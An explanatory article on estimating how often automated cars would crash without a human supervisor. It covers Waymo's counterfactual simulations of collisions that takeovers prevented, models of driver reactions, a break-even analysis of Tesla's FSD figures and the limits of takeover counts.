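Other carmakers offer little to compare with Tesla's figures. General Motors claims that drivers using Super Cruise, its hands-free system, have covered 700 million miles without an at-fault crash. As Koopman notes, at-fault crashes are only some of all crashes, so the claim doesn't give a crash rate. At FSD's highway rate, drivers would have about 83 major collisions over the same distance, including some caused by other drivers.

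Fault is also a poor measure for a Level 2 system, because the human is responsible for supervising it at all times. If the system fails to brake and the driver fails to notice, a company or an insurer can attribute the crash to the driver. For a useful comparison with FSD on highways, General Motors would have to publish every Super Cruise crash in which an airbag deployed, regardless of fault, and the rate of such crashes for the same cars on the same roads with the system off.

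## Simulating the collisions that a human takeover prevented

A company can simulate what would have happened in the seconds after each takeover if the supervising driver had left the system in control. These counterfactual simulations let the company estimate how many collisions its drivers prevented.

Schwall and colleagues simulated the collisions that takeovers prevented in Waymo's test driving around Phoenix in 2019, which covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. Across those miles and another 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020, they counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. But the simulated count is less certain, because it depends on how people nearby would have reacted if the operator had not taken over.

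### From a takeover to a simulated contact

The method has five steps:

1. Engineers load the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data.
2. The driving software controls the simulated car from that point. Schwall and colleagues used the version that was running on the real car at the time.
3. The engineers compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the car never occupies the same space as someone else at the same moment, they record no contact.
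4. If the paths do overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded path with a modelled human reaction, where a person would probably have behaved differently, and check again.
5. If the two still touch, the engineers grade the contact using the type of object, the impact speed and the angle.

The simulation has to model how other road users would react, because their recorded paths are partly responses to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues describe a robotaxi that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The car behind has no reason to slow down, so its recorded path runs through the place where the simulated robotaxi is braking. This overlap shouldn't count as a collision, because a real driver would probably have braked too.

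Waymo's reaction models cover only the short period after a surprise. The modelled person brakes or swerves, within human limits, after a reaction time. Waymo varies this time with the situation, because people respond quickly when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard and more slowly when a danger develops gradually (Waymo, 2022). It calibrated the models with recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and has separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

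The simulated car must also behave like the real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of hard braking, where the simulated car must respond to a braking profile as the actual vehicle does. If the simulated brakes were too strong, some collisions would appear as near-misses.

### What the simulations found

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, the operators must have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles or so. Schwall and colleagues counted every end of automated driving as a takeover, whatever the reason, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

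The table sorts the contacts by the ISO 26262 severity classes, from S0 (no injury expected) upwards.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 53% |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| S1, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 62% |

The simulated share is roughly the share of contacts that the operators prevented. Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, after the operator had taken over. Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated versions because the impacts were moderately worse without the takeover. One of the 18 actual contacts involved a driverless car, which had no operator to prevent it. The operators therefore prevented 27 of the other 46 contacts, or 59%, and made two more less severe. Leaving out the driverless crash also raises the simulated share of airbag-level contacts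 from 63% to 71%.

The share differs by severity, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the differences. The type of crash makes a much clearer difference:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly with crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped Waymo | 1 | 2 |
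| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

An operator who sees a car about to cross the road ahead can brake, but can do little about a car approaching from behind. As a result, the actual contacts were mostly gentle rear-end collisions, while the simulated ones were mostly angled collisions and sideswipes. Supervision changes the mix of crashes as well as their number, so multiplying the crash count by a single factor would not correct for its effect.

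Four of the five simulated contacts at airbag level were angled. In one, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo braked from 44 mph to 31 mph before the impact. The most severe, which was close to the boundary between S1 and S2, occurred when an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo's path and the Waymo could slow by only 12 mph. No contact was graded S2 or S3, but this is weak evidence over only 6.1 million miles, as Schwall and colleagues acknowledge.

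In nearly all 47 cases, another road user had broken a rule or made some other error, but the software might still have done better. In four of the simulated contacts, a car tried to pass the Waymo on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. An insurer might blame the overtaking driver in all four cases, but the human operators took over and avoided a collision, whereas the simulated software turned and collided.

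Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch the road and the system. An ordinary customer supervising a Level 2 car may therefore prevent a smaller share of collisions.

### One takeover, worked through

An invented version of the pedestrian example shows how sensitive the result can be. A robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a car 18 metres behind it at the same speed. A pedestrian walks towards the kerb and the software begins an emergency stop. The operator sees that the pedestrian is waiting, takes over and drives on without a collision.

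In the simulation, the robotaxi brakes at 7.5 m/s² and stops after 15 metres. The car behind therefore has 18 + 15 = 33 metres in which to stop. Suppose its driver brakes just as hard, after a delay:

**stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

With a reaction time of 1 second, the car needs 15 + 15 = 30 metres to stop and stops 3 metres short of the robotaxi. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it needs 37.5 metres and hits the robotaxi at 18 mph. With the shorter reaction time, the company records nothing; with the longer one, it records a collision in which each car's velocity changes by 9 mph, if they weigh the same.

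The limit is 1.2 seconds, the time gap between the cars. A driver could realistically respond faster or slower than that. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulate people responding to a car that brakes hard ahead of them in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their modelled driver typically reacts in about 1 second when the gap is short, but takes 1.4 seconds in one example at 15 metres per second with a slightly longer gap. In the invented case, a driver who took 1.4 seconds would hit the robotaxi at about 15 mph.

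Now suppose that reaction times vary among drivers as follows. The shares are invented.

| Reaction time | Share of drivers | Outcome | Delta-V of each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 25% | Stops 6 metres short | – |
| 1.0 second | 35% | Stops 3 metres short | – |
| 1.5 seconds | 25% | Hits at 18 mph | 9 mph |
| 2.0 seconds | 15% | Hits at 30 mph | 15 mph |

The probability of a collision is 40%, and the probability of one with a delta-V of at least 10 mph, where Schwall and colleagues expect front airbags to deploy, is 15%. If the fleet had 100 such takeovers, a model that used only the median reaction time of 1 second would count zero collisions instead of about 40. If the model used only a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it would count 100.

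A company can avoid this problem by adding up probabilities:

**expected collisions = sum over all takeovers of the probability of a collision**

This also includes the rare, severe outcomes of slow reactions, which a typical reaction time leaves out. Waymo uses both single reactions and ranges of reactions internally, but Schwall and colleagues reported results from single reactions for "transparency and simplicity". They say that using probabilities could improve the method. They also acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that other collisions might have happened if, for example, another driver had been distracted at the wrong moment.

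### Where the estimate can go wrong

The overlap check introduces its own bias, which makes the count too low, though it's hard to say by how much. Waymo models other people's reactions only if the simulated car overlaps with someone's recorded path. Modelled reactions can therefore remove a collision or change its severity, but they can't add one where there was no overlap. Suppose an operator takes over and sounds the horn, and a pedestrian who was about to step into the road stays on the kerb. The recorded pedestrian never enters the road, so the simulated car drives past without contact, even though the car might have hit the pedestrian without the horn.

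Outsiders can't check the reaction models that Waymo used, because they are proprietary. Engineers also have to make some judgements case by case. In the simulated head-on collision, a car driving on the wrong side of the road at night hit the Waymo at 29 mph after the Waymo had stopped. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. That assumption didn't favour Waymo, because it added a collision to the company's total, but another company could assume that the driver would react in time without readers noticing.

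Simulating only a few seconds after the takeover keeps the result close to what the sensors recorded. The sensors recorded the scene from the path that the operator drove, so the recordings become less suitable for simulating what the car would have encountered as the simulated car moves away from that path. But a short simulation can miss collisions that take longer to develop. If an operator takes over because the car has stopped across a junction, another vehicle might not have hit it until half a minute later.

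The severity grade also covers only the first impact. Schwall and colleagues justify this with police data from Waymo's service area, where a later impact was worse than the first in about 1% of collisions between vehicles and 5% of fatal ones. Leaving out later impacts matters little for minor contacts, but more for estimating deaths.

Each choice of software version has a drawback. Schwall and colleagues used the 2019 software, which Waymo had already improved by the time they published. Newer software would have been more relevant to passengers, but its developers had learned from those same takeovers, so it would probably have done better on them than on new situations. The original version gives a fairer count, provided the company says which version it used and keeps simulating takeovers with later ones.

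A takeover can also cause a crash, for example when an operator brakes needlessly in front of a closely following car. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined the order of events in automated-vehicle crashes and found that a collision immediately followed 68% of the takeovers. This doesn't show that the takeovers caused the collisions, since operators also take over when they see a crash coming. To identify the crashes that takeovers caused, a company would have to simulate each crash that followed a takeover and subtract those that the system would have avoided by itself. Both post-takeover contacts that Schwall and colleagues singled out would have been worse without the takeover.

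If a robotaxi passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist and the operator does nothing, there is no takeover to simulate. Leaving out such near-misses doesn't bias the collision count in the way that leaving out takeovers would, because similar encounters that end in contact are counted as actual contacts. But it loses information about how close the system came to a collision, as does leaving out simulated takeovers that end just short of contact.

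One remedy is to record how close each encounter came to a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by the smallest time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Zero is a crash, up to half a second is a near-crash, up to one second is a high-risk encounter, and up to two seconds is a minor conflict. Readers could use such grades to tell whether the takeovers without simulated contact were harmless or narrow escapes.

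### How realistic are the simulated people?

Driver models that seem reasonable in theory can fail badly when researchers test them on real situations. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published model on 3,279 real lane changes and then exposed it to the same conditions. The modelled driver crashed or left the road in 41.7% of the cases.

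Regulators also have to decide which collisions a person could have prevented. To help with this, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in and the human driver avoided a collision.

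| Compared with the human driver | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The first model is too slow to represent a careful driver, and the second is probably too cautious. Near-crashes are a slightly unfair test because they include only situations that someone escaped, so even a good model of an average driver might crash in a few of them. A model of a careful driver should still avoid those crashes. In a takeover simulation, the first model would tend to produce too many collisions and the second too few.

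Schumann and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo have built a more flexible model. The modelled driver predicts several possible movements of the other vehicle, accumulates evidence that the current plan is failing, and then chooses a new combination of braking and steering. The researchers adjusted the model to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

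Schumann and colleagues ran each situation dozens of times, because the model's choices vary at random, and reported the share of runs that ended in a collision. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car situation, the modelled driver collided in 82.3% of runs, and most human participants collided too. When the researchers let the modelled driver consider ten times as many manoeuvres, the share fell to 51.6%. A company that simulated takeovers with the larger number of manoeuvres would predict about 31 fewer collisions per 100 such cases, so it should test how much its results depend on settings like this.

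The model also varies less than real people do. In one version of the right-turn situation, about a tenth of the human participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted. The model does not represent distraction. A simulation that leaves out the drivers who react most slowly will miss some of the worst collisions. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes driver models from the European project BERTHA that are designed to capture more of this diversity.

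In June 2026, Waymo introduced a reference driver called ReD, built on the work with Delft, and released the research code for non-commercial use (Waymo, 2026). Other researchers can now look for faults in the reaction model, which they couldn't do with the 2020 models. They would still need Waymo's recordings and driving software to repeat a takeover simulation. Waymo presents ReD mainly as a standard for judging its own system, not as a way to simulate the people around it.

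Researchers also test whole populations of simulated road users. The usual tests measure how far a predicted path lies from the recorded one. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), good results on these tests don't reliably show how realistic the simulated road users are when they have to react to one another. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, instead runs each scenario many times and compares nine features of the simulated driving, such as speeds, distances and collisions, with recorded traffic, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). But recorded traffic contains few emergencies, so a high score is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic in the last second before a crash.

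*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, draws on earlier work to argue that the gap between simulation and reality must be small enough for the task at hand. It cites a demanding version of this standard, which requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in its near-misses and in the rates, types and severities of its crashes. That version would be the right one for takeover simulations, since companies use them to count collisions. The most direct test would be to compare the simulated contacts of a supervised fleet with the actual contacts the same software later had on the same streets without an operator.

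Simulated sensor data need a separate check. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real road scenes with synthetic copies and found that a perception system can produce the same output for both while relying on different parts of the image. Matching outputs were at best a weak sign that the system had used the same evidence. This problem affects takeover simulations less than other simulations, because they start from real recordings.

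### Do other developers publish such counts?

Schwall and colleagues called their paper the first to list every actual and simulated contact over millions of automated miles. Waymo's main safety page now reports actual driverless crashes instead. Takeover simulations matter more for companies whose cars have driven mostly or only under human supervision.

The counts would be useful only if those companies also published their mileage, and IIHS found that few operators do. Tesla does, but its collision rates include only collisions that happened.

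### Replaying crashes that humans had

Simulation can also address whether an automated car would have avoided crashes that people had. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who would use the results. After excluding vehicles and roads unlike Waymo's, the researchers had 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. They then simulated Waymo's software in place of these drivers, one at a time.

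If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo that obeyed the limit would have reached the junction later and missed the other car by luck. The researchers therefore timed the Waymo's approach in each simulation so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the collision, ran every simulation five times and used the worst result. These choices make the test harder for Waymo.

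The results depended on whether the software replaced the "initiator," who made the first unexpected move, or the "responder," who had to react to it.

| Role | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is unsurprising, because these drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned in front of oncoming traffic. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by definition, as long as it works normally, and Scanlon and colleagues did not simulate breakdowns. The responder results are more informative. In one of the four collisions that became less severe, the impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13 mph and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In all three unchanged cases, another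 vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Some of the people in these crashes were drunk or distracted, so Waymo also modelled a reference driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. It is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and it drives more consistently than any real person. It reacts after a single estimated time that depends on the situation, then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

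*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released by Waymo in 2022) compares Waymo's software with NIEON in the 16 responder cases that required an emergency manoeuvre and that the Waymo had some chance of avoiding. The software prevented 12 of the collisions, compared with 10 for NIEON. It reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, which left less than half as much risk. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of NIEON's six collisions, the modelled driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

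A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The comparison also covers only the last moments before a crash, because Scanlon and colleagues gave NIEON the Waymo's speed and position at the start of each emergency. NIEON therefore benefits from the software's careful driving up to that point. In one case, however, the Waymo was driving at the speed limit and the original driver had been going slightly slower, so NIEON hit the other car harder than the human had.

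Waymo also runs a much larger set of such tests. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026), these also involve conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. They can measure how well the software responds to human mistakes, but not how often it makes its own mistakes.

### Why avoided human crashes don't cancel takeovers

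Subtracting one of Waymo's two simulation counts from the other would be misleading, because they cover crashes of different severity and different sets of drivers. The software avoided a collision in 84 of the 91 simulated roles from fatal crashes. Those crashes were drawn from everyone who drove in Chandler over ten years, and some of the 84 roles are two sides of the same crash. Operators prevented or softened 29 contacts, all relatively mild, in 6.1 million miles of Waymo's own driving.

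How researchers select the cases is a more basic problem. People crashed in every reconstructed case, so the software can't have more collisions than they did. The set leaves out the situations that people handled safely but the software would not have. Takeovers are one of the few places where those situations show up. Scanlon and colleagues warn that their 2021 results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety, partly because they exclude crashes that the automated system might start.

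Subtracting the human crashes that the system would have avoided would also count the same benefit twice. Suppose a supervised fleet has 4 crashes, and simulations show that its operators prevented another 6. The system alone would have had 10 crashes, 17% fewer than the 12 that human drivers would have had over the same miles. The company then simulates its software in those 12 human crashes and finds that it would have avoided 9. If it subtracts those 9 from the system's 10, it is left with 1 crash and can advertise a 92% reduction. But comparing 10 with 12 already credits the system for the 9, because the human total includes them. The system's 10 crashes would be made up of 3 that people also have and 7 that they don't.

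## Estimating the crash rate without a driver from supervised driving

A company that has simulated its takeovers can estimate how often its system would have crashed with nobody at the wheel. It starts with the crashes that happened, adds those that supervisors prevented and subtracts those that supervisors caused:

**unsupervised crash rate = (actual crashes + sum of the collision probabilities of takeovers − crashes that takeovers caused) ÷ miles**

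The sum covers only takeovers that ended without a crash. A crash that followed a takeover is already among the actual crashes, and the company subtracts it only if the system would have avoided it. All the counts must use the same severity.

Suppose a supervised fleet has 6 airbag crashes in 10 million miles, one of them because a supervisor braked needlessly. When its takeovers are simulated without the supervisor stepping in, 40 have a 10% chance of an airbag crash, another 10 have a 50% chance, and thousands more have none. The takeovers therefore prevented an expected 4 + 5 = 9 crashes. The system alone would have had 6 + 9 − 1 = 14 crashes, or 1.4 per million miles, compared with the observed rate of 0.6.

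There is a shorter version for readers who have only the observed rate. If supervisors prevent a share *h* of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and cause none, then:

**unsupervised crash rate = observed crash rate ÷ (1 − h)**

If supervisors prevent half of the would-be crashes, the true rate is twice the observed one. If they prevent 90%, it is ten times the observed rate, and if they prevent 95%, twenty times. The better the supervisors are, the more precisely a company has to know *h*. The short version is also useless for a fleet with no crashes, because it gives a true rate of zero for any value of *h* below 100%.

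### Waymo's 2019 test miles

Schwall and colleagues published the contact data needed for this calculation. At airbag level, Waymo had 3 actual crashes and 5 simulated ones over about 6.2 million miles. As far as the published data show, no takeover caused a crash at this level, so no crashes need to be subtracted from the total.

One of the 3 actual crashes happened in driverless mode, when another car hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo had no supervisor, so this crash doesn't belong in an estimate based on supervised driving. The table gives the result with and without the crash, and shows 95% Poisson intervals in brackets.

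| Airbag-level crashes | Actual only, per million miles | Actual and simulated, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All miles | 3 crashes: 0.5 (0.1 to 1.4) | 8 crashes: 1.3 (0.6 to 2.6) |
| Supervised miles only | 2 crashes: 0.3 (0.04 to 1.2) | 7 crashes: 1.1 (0.5 to 2.4) |

The correction greatly changes the comparison with human driving. Waymo's human baseline for Phoenix is now 1.32 airbag crashes per million miles, though it covers different years and a larger area than the 2019 tests. The supervised cars' actual rate was 75% below that baseline. The estimate for the software alone is only 13% below it, with an interval from 65% below to 79% above.

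These intervals allow for chance in the number of crashes but not for errors in the simulation. If only three of the five simulated crashes would really have happened, the estimate for supervised miles would fall from 1.1 to 0.8 per million.

The driverless miles from that period are too few to settle the question. One airbag crash in 65,000 miles is a rate of 15 per million miles, with an interval from 0.4 to 86. Schwall and colleagues also chose the end date to include that crash, which was candid but biases the rate upwards.

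Operators prevent some types of crash far more often than others, so a company should estimate the rate of each type separately and then add the rates. Waymo had one actual angled contact and 14 simulated ones, but multiplying the one actual contact by the overall ratio of 47 to 18 would give fewer than 3 instead of 15.

### A break-even share for Tesla

Tesla has published no estimate of the collisions that its customers prevent with FSD, so nobody can calculate the system's unsupervised rate. It is still possible to work out how large the prevented share would have to be for the system alone to do worse than people. Tesla's February 2026 figures were one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features:

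**break-even share = 1 − (2.2 ÷ 5.3) ≈ 58%**

| Share of would-be major collisions that drivers prevent | FSD alone: miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 million |
| 25% | 4.0 million |
| 50% | 2.7 million |
| 58% | 2.2 million, the same as manual Teslas with active safety features |
| 75% | 1.3 million |
| 88% | About 660,000, the same as Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle |
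| 95% | About 270,000 |

This is only an illustration, but the arithmetic applies to any supervised system. The break-even share always equals the advertised reduction in crashes. In Tesla's 2025 data, it therefore ranges from 40% on local roads to 69% on arterials, and is 49% after matching the mix of roads. It is lower still if drivers also choose easier conditions for FSD.

At a share of 58%, drivers would have prevented about 1,170 major collisions over FSD's 4.4 billion miles, or one every 3.8 million miles. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with FSD would prevent one about every 380 years. Almost every owner could truthfully say they had never prevented a major collision, even if the system alone were more dangerous than a person driving the same car.

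Waymo's operators prevented 5 of 7 airbag-level crashes, or 71%. If drivers supervising FSD prevented the same share, FSD alone would have about one major collision per 1.5 million miles, worse than manually driven Teslas but better than the average US vehicle. But with only seven crashes, the 95% interval for the share runs from 29% to 96%, which gives FSD a range from one major collision per 3.8 million miles to one per 200,000. The share may also differ for FSD because Waymo's operators were trained and supervised different software, and because Waymo counted airbag deployments in any vehicle, while Tesla counts restraint deployments only in its own.

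### Why takeover counts mislead

The number of takeovers per mile, which companies and journalists often use as a simpler sign of progress, is a poor measure of crash risk because very few takeovers prevent a collision. In Waymo's 2019 tests, simulations suggested that fewer than one takeover in a thousand prevented a contact of any severity. A company could halve its takeovers by improving the car's choice of lane without changing its crash risk.

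Definitions of a takeover also differ. Schwall and colleagues used a broader one than California's. Tesla, on its fixed routes in European cities, counted only takeovers within predefined test encounters, such as junctions or crossings, and left out those on the stretches in between.

Publishing the count also creates a bad incentive. A company can lower the count, and so make its system look better, by testing on quieter roads or by telling its operators to wait longer before they step in. Waiting longer puts people in more danger.

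A falling takeover rate is therefore ambiguous. Tesla's European dashboard presents falling disengagement rates as a sign that FSD "is becoming safer even as drivers rely on it more". As evidence, it cites a study of driver fatigue that counts fatigue events but gives no disengagement rates. Even if the rates did fall, drivers who had come to trust the system might have been letting more of its mistakes pass.

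A takeover count is still of some use in the formula. Tesla's fixed-route tests had 2,267 failed encounters, each ending in a takeover, over about 14,000 miles. At the collision rate of manually driven Teslas on busy urban streets in Europe, human drivers would have had about 0.02 collisions over that distance. FSD without a driver would do as well only if fewer than about 1 in 100,000 failed encounters led to a collision.

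That seems implausibly low for a group that includes 846 failures at traffic lights. The comparison is rough, because one takeover could count as several failures and Tesla chose difficult routes, where people would crash more often too. Even if these two problems changed the result by a factor of ten, the risk per failure would still have to be tiny. The tests give little support for removing the driver from the 2025 version on those streets.

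### Critical interventions and crowdsourced trackers

One response is to count only "critical" interventions, those that someone judges necessary to avoid a crash or a dangerous violation. This improves the count by excluding takeovers for parking spaces and missed exits. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of driving software that learns the whole task from data, recommends using interventions and signs of near-misses as leading indicators, alongside collision rates at several severities.

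The estimate also requires knowing how many critical interventions prevented a crash. Suppose a system needs one critical intervention every 1,000 miles. Based on the Tesla figures above, it would do worse without a driver than manual driving if more than about 1 in 3,800 of those interventions prevented a major collision. Nobody can judge by eye whether the share is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so the number of interventions is little use for assessing safety without a simulation of each case.

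Whether a takeover is labeled safety-critical also depends on who applies the label. Tesla classed none of its 2,267 failed encounters as safety-critical, although by its own test criteria each takeover was necessary for safety or to obey the law. Another company might have called hundreds of them critical. The labels would be easier to compare if a computer applied the same rule to every takeover, such as a simulated time to collision below one second.

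Crowdsourced trackers, such as the FSD Community Tracker, collect reports from owners who log their drives and classify their own interventions. They provide a public record of takeovers by software version, which Tesla does not publish. If the same people drive the same routes before and after an update, a large change in their reports is worth taking seriously.

The trackers are a much weaker measure of absolute safety. The volunteers are enthusiasts, and some seek out junctions where the previous version failed. Others may hesitate to record a failure that reflects badly on a car they like. Owners who take over also can't know whether the system would have braked a moment later. At the break-even share, a tracker would include, on average, only one prevented major collision per 3.8 million logged miles.

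### Supervisors who miss failures

When supervisors are less attentive, crashes rise and takeovers that prevent a crash fall. Suppose a system would have 10 crashes over some distance without supervision. Attentive supervisors prevent 8, so the company sees 2 crashes. If their attention slips and they prevent only 5, the company sees 5 crashes and three fewer of these takeovers. The software would then look better by its takeover count and worse by its crash count, though it hasn't changed. The main advantage of the full formula over either count alone is that it gives 10 both times, because each missed takeover becomes an actual crash.

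A better system can also produce more crashes if drivers trust it more. If the number of crashes that would happen without a driver falls from 10 to 6, but the share that drivers prevent falls from 80% to 60%, actual crashes rise from 2 to 2.4.

People can fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor, now at Waymo, and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. The car then approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane and did not avoid it. Twenty-one people crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they didn't realize in time that they had to act.

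A single surprise on a test track can't give a value of *h* for ordinary traffic. But the result is a warning about using gaze as a measure of supervision, and gaze is most of what Tesla has published:

- Drivers had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America. That is a small share, but it amounts to about 13 million lane changes.
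- In 16,013 lane changes with FSD by Tesla's engineering cars in Europe, about 92% of drivers made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before crossing the line. In manual driving, the figures were 91% for changes to the left and 81% to the right. Tesla counts a glance at the car's screen as a relevant check.
- On North American highways, the monitoring system detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. The FSD sample covers 1.6 million miles, about 0.1% of the system's highway mileage in 2025.

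Tesla considers the lane-change results "strong evidence against overreliance". They are decent evidence that FSD does not make drivers stop looking around before a lane change, but they don't show how often drivers notice that the system is about to make a mistake. The European glance data also come from engineering cars, not customers' cars. Tesla could test overreliance more directly by measuring how long drivers take to respond in the cases where its simulations predict a collision.

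Trained operators can fail too. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone.

### What a crash rate doesn't settle

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the situations in which supervisors let the system drive. When a supervisor takes over before a confusing junction and switches the system back on afterwards, the simulation covers only a few seconds, and the rest of the junction is missing from both the crash count and the mileage. A snowstorm in which nobody turned the system on is missing too. A driverless car has to get through these situations or recognise beforehand that it can't.

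A car without a driver must also be able to stop safely by itself. A supervised car seldom has to, because the person takes over first. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A human driver would very probably have stayed stopped. Supervised crash rates could hardly have revealed this fault, because it affected what the car did after a crash.

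A car that stops too readily could strand itself and block a fire engine, yet might never appear in a crash count. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release, one of which covers cars that stop, strand themselves or slow down improperly. Waymo compares the predicted rates of these events with targets, looking separately at stops near high-speed routes, delays to other traffic and cars that staff have to retrieve.

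A driverless service removes the supervisor but adds remote staff, who may prevent some crashes and, as with Tesla's robotaxis, may be driving during others. The formula estimates the crash rate with no human help, so it can overestimate the service's rate. It can also omit risks that supervised cars don't have, such as a lost connection or too few remote assistants on a busy night.

A crash rate also doesn't determine who is responsible. Under J3016, a Level 2 system with an excellent record remains Level 2 as long as its maker intends a driver to supervise it at all times. Dropping that requirement also has consequences for liability, and a low crash rate doesn't oblige a company to accept them.

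### What companies published before removing the driver

Waymo removed the operator well before it published anything like the estimate above. It gave its first driverless ride on public roads in 2015. By early 2020, according to Schwall and colleagues, it was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, 5% to 10% of them with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) shows that the company released the simulated contacts in October 2020, after opening the driverless service to the public, so outsiders could check the decision to remove the operator only afterwards. Waymo's own staff had more evidence, because the simulated contacts came from one of the methods the company uses to decide whether a system is ready, which it describes in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

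Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix now has 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the 1.1 estimated from supervised driving and below the bottom of that estimate's interval. The most likely reason is newer software, because the estimate describes the 2019 version. The simulations may also have included collisions that would not have happened. The outcome therefore doesn't validate the method, though the estimate was too high rather than too low, which is the safer error. The uncorrected supervised rate of 0.3 almost exactly matches the current rate, but this is probably a coincidence, because it would mean that the operators prevented no crashes or that later improvements offset the crashes they prevented.

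Waymo now routinely uses a version of the formula. One of the twelve criteria in Favarò and colleagues combines actual and simulated collisions into a predicted rate per million miles at each severity, and compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. Other criteria cover what the rate can miss, such as cybersecurity, traffic rules and rare situations with a high potential for injury. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company repeats the review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles.

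No single criterion determines the outcome, though Favarò and colleagues add that a single event has blocked a deployment. Waymo's Safety Board can also approve a release with limits on total mileage, driving conditions and the amount of driving in each city. A mileage limit is sensible when the estimate is uncertain. With the 2019 figures, the first 100,000 driverless miles would bring about 0.1 airbag crashes, or 0.2 at the top of the interval. Waymo then checks whether the cars perform as predicted before expanding.

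Favarò and colleagues publish neither the thresholds nor any past predictions, so readers can't tell how strict the review is or how accurate its predictions have been. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a reason to wait before setting a common threshold, but Waymo could still publish its own. Its service has grown far beyond its cautious start, and Waymo has told California's regulator that it provides more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week.

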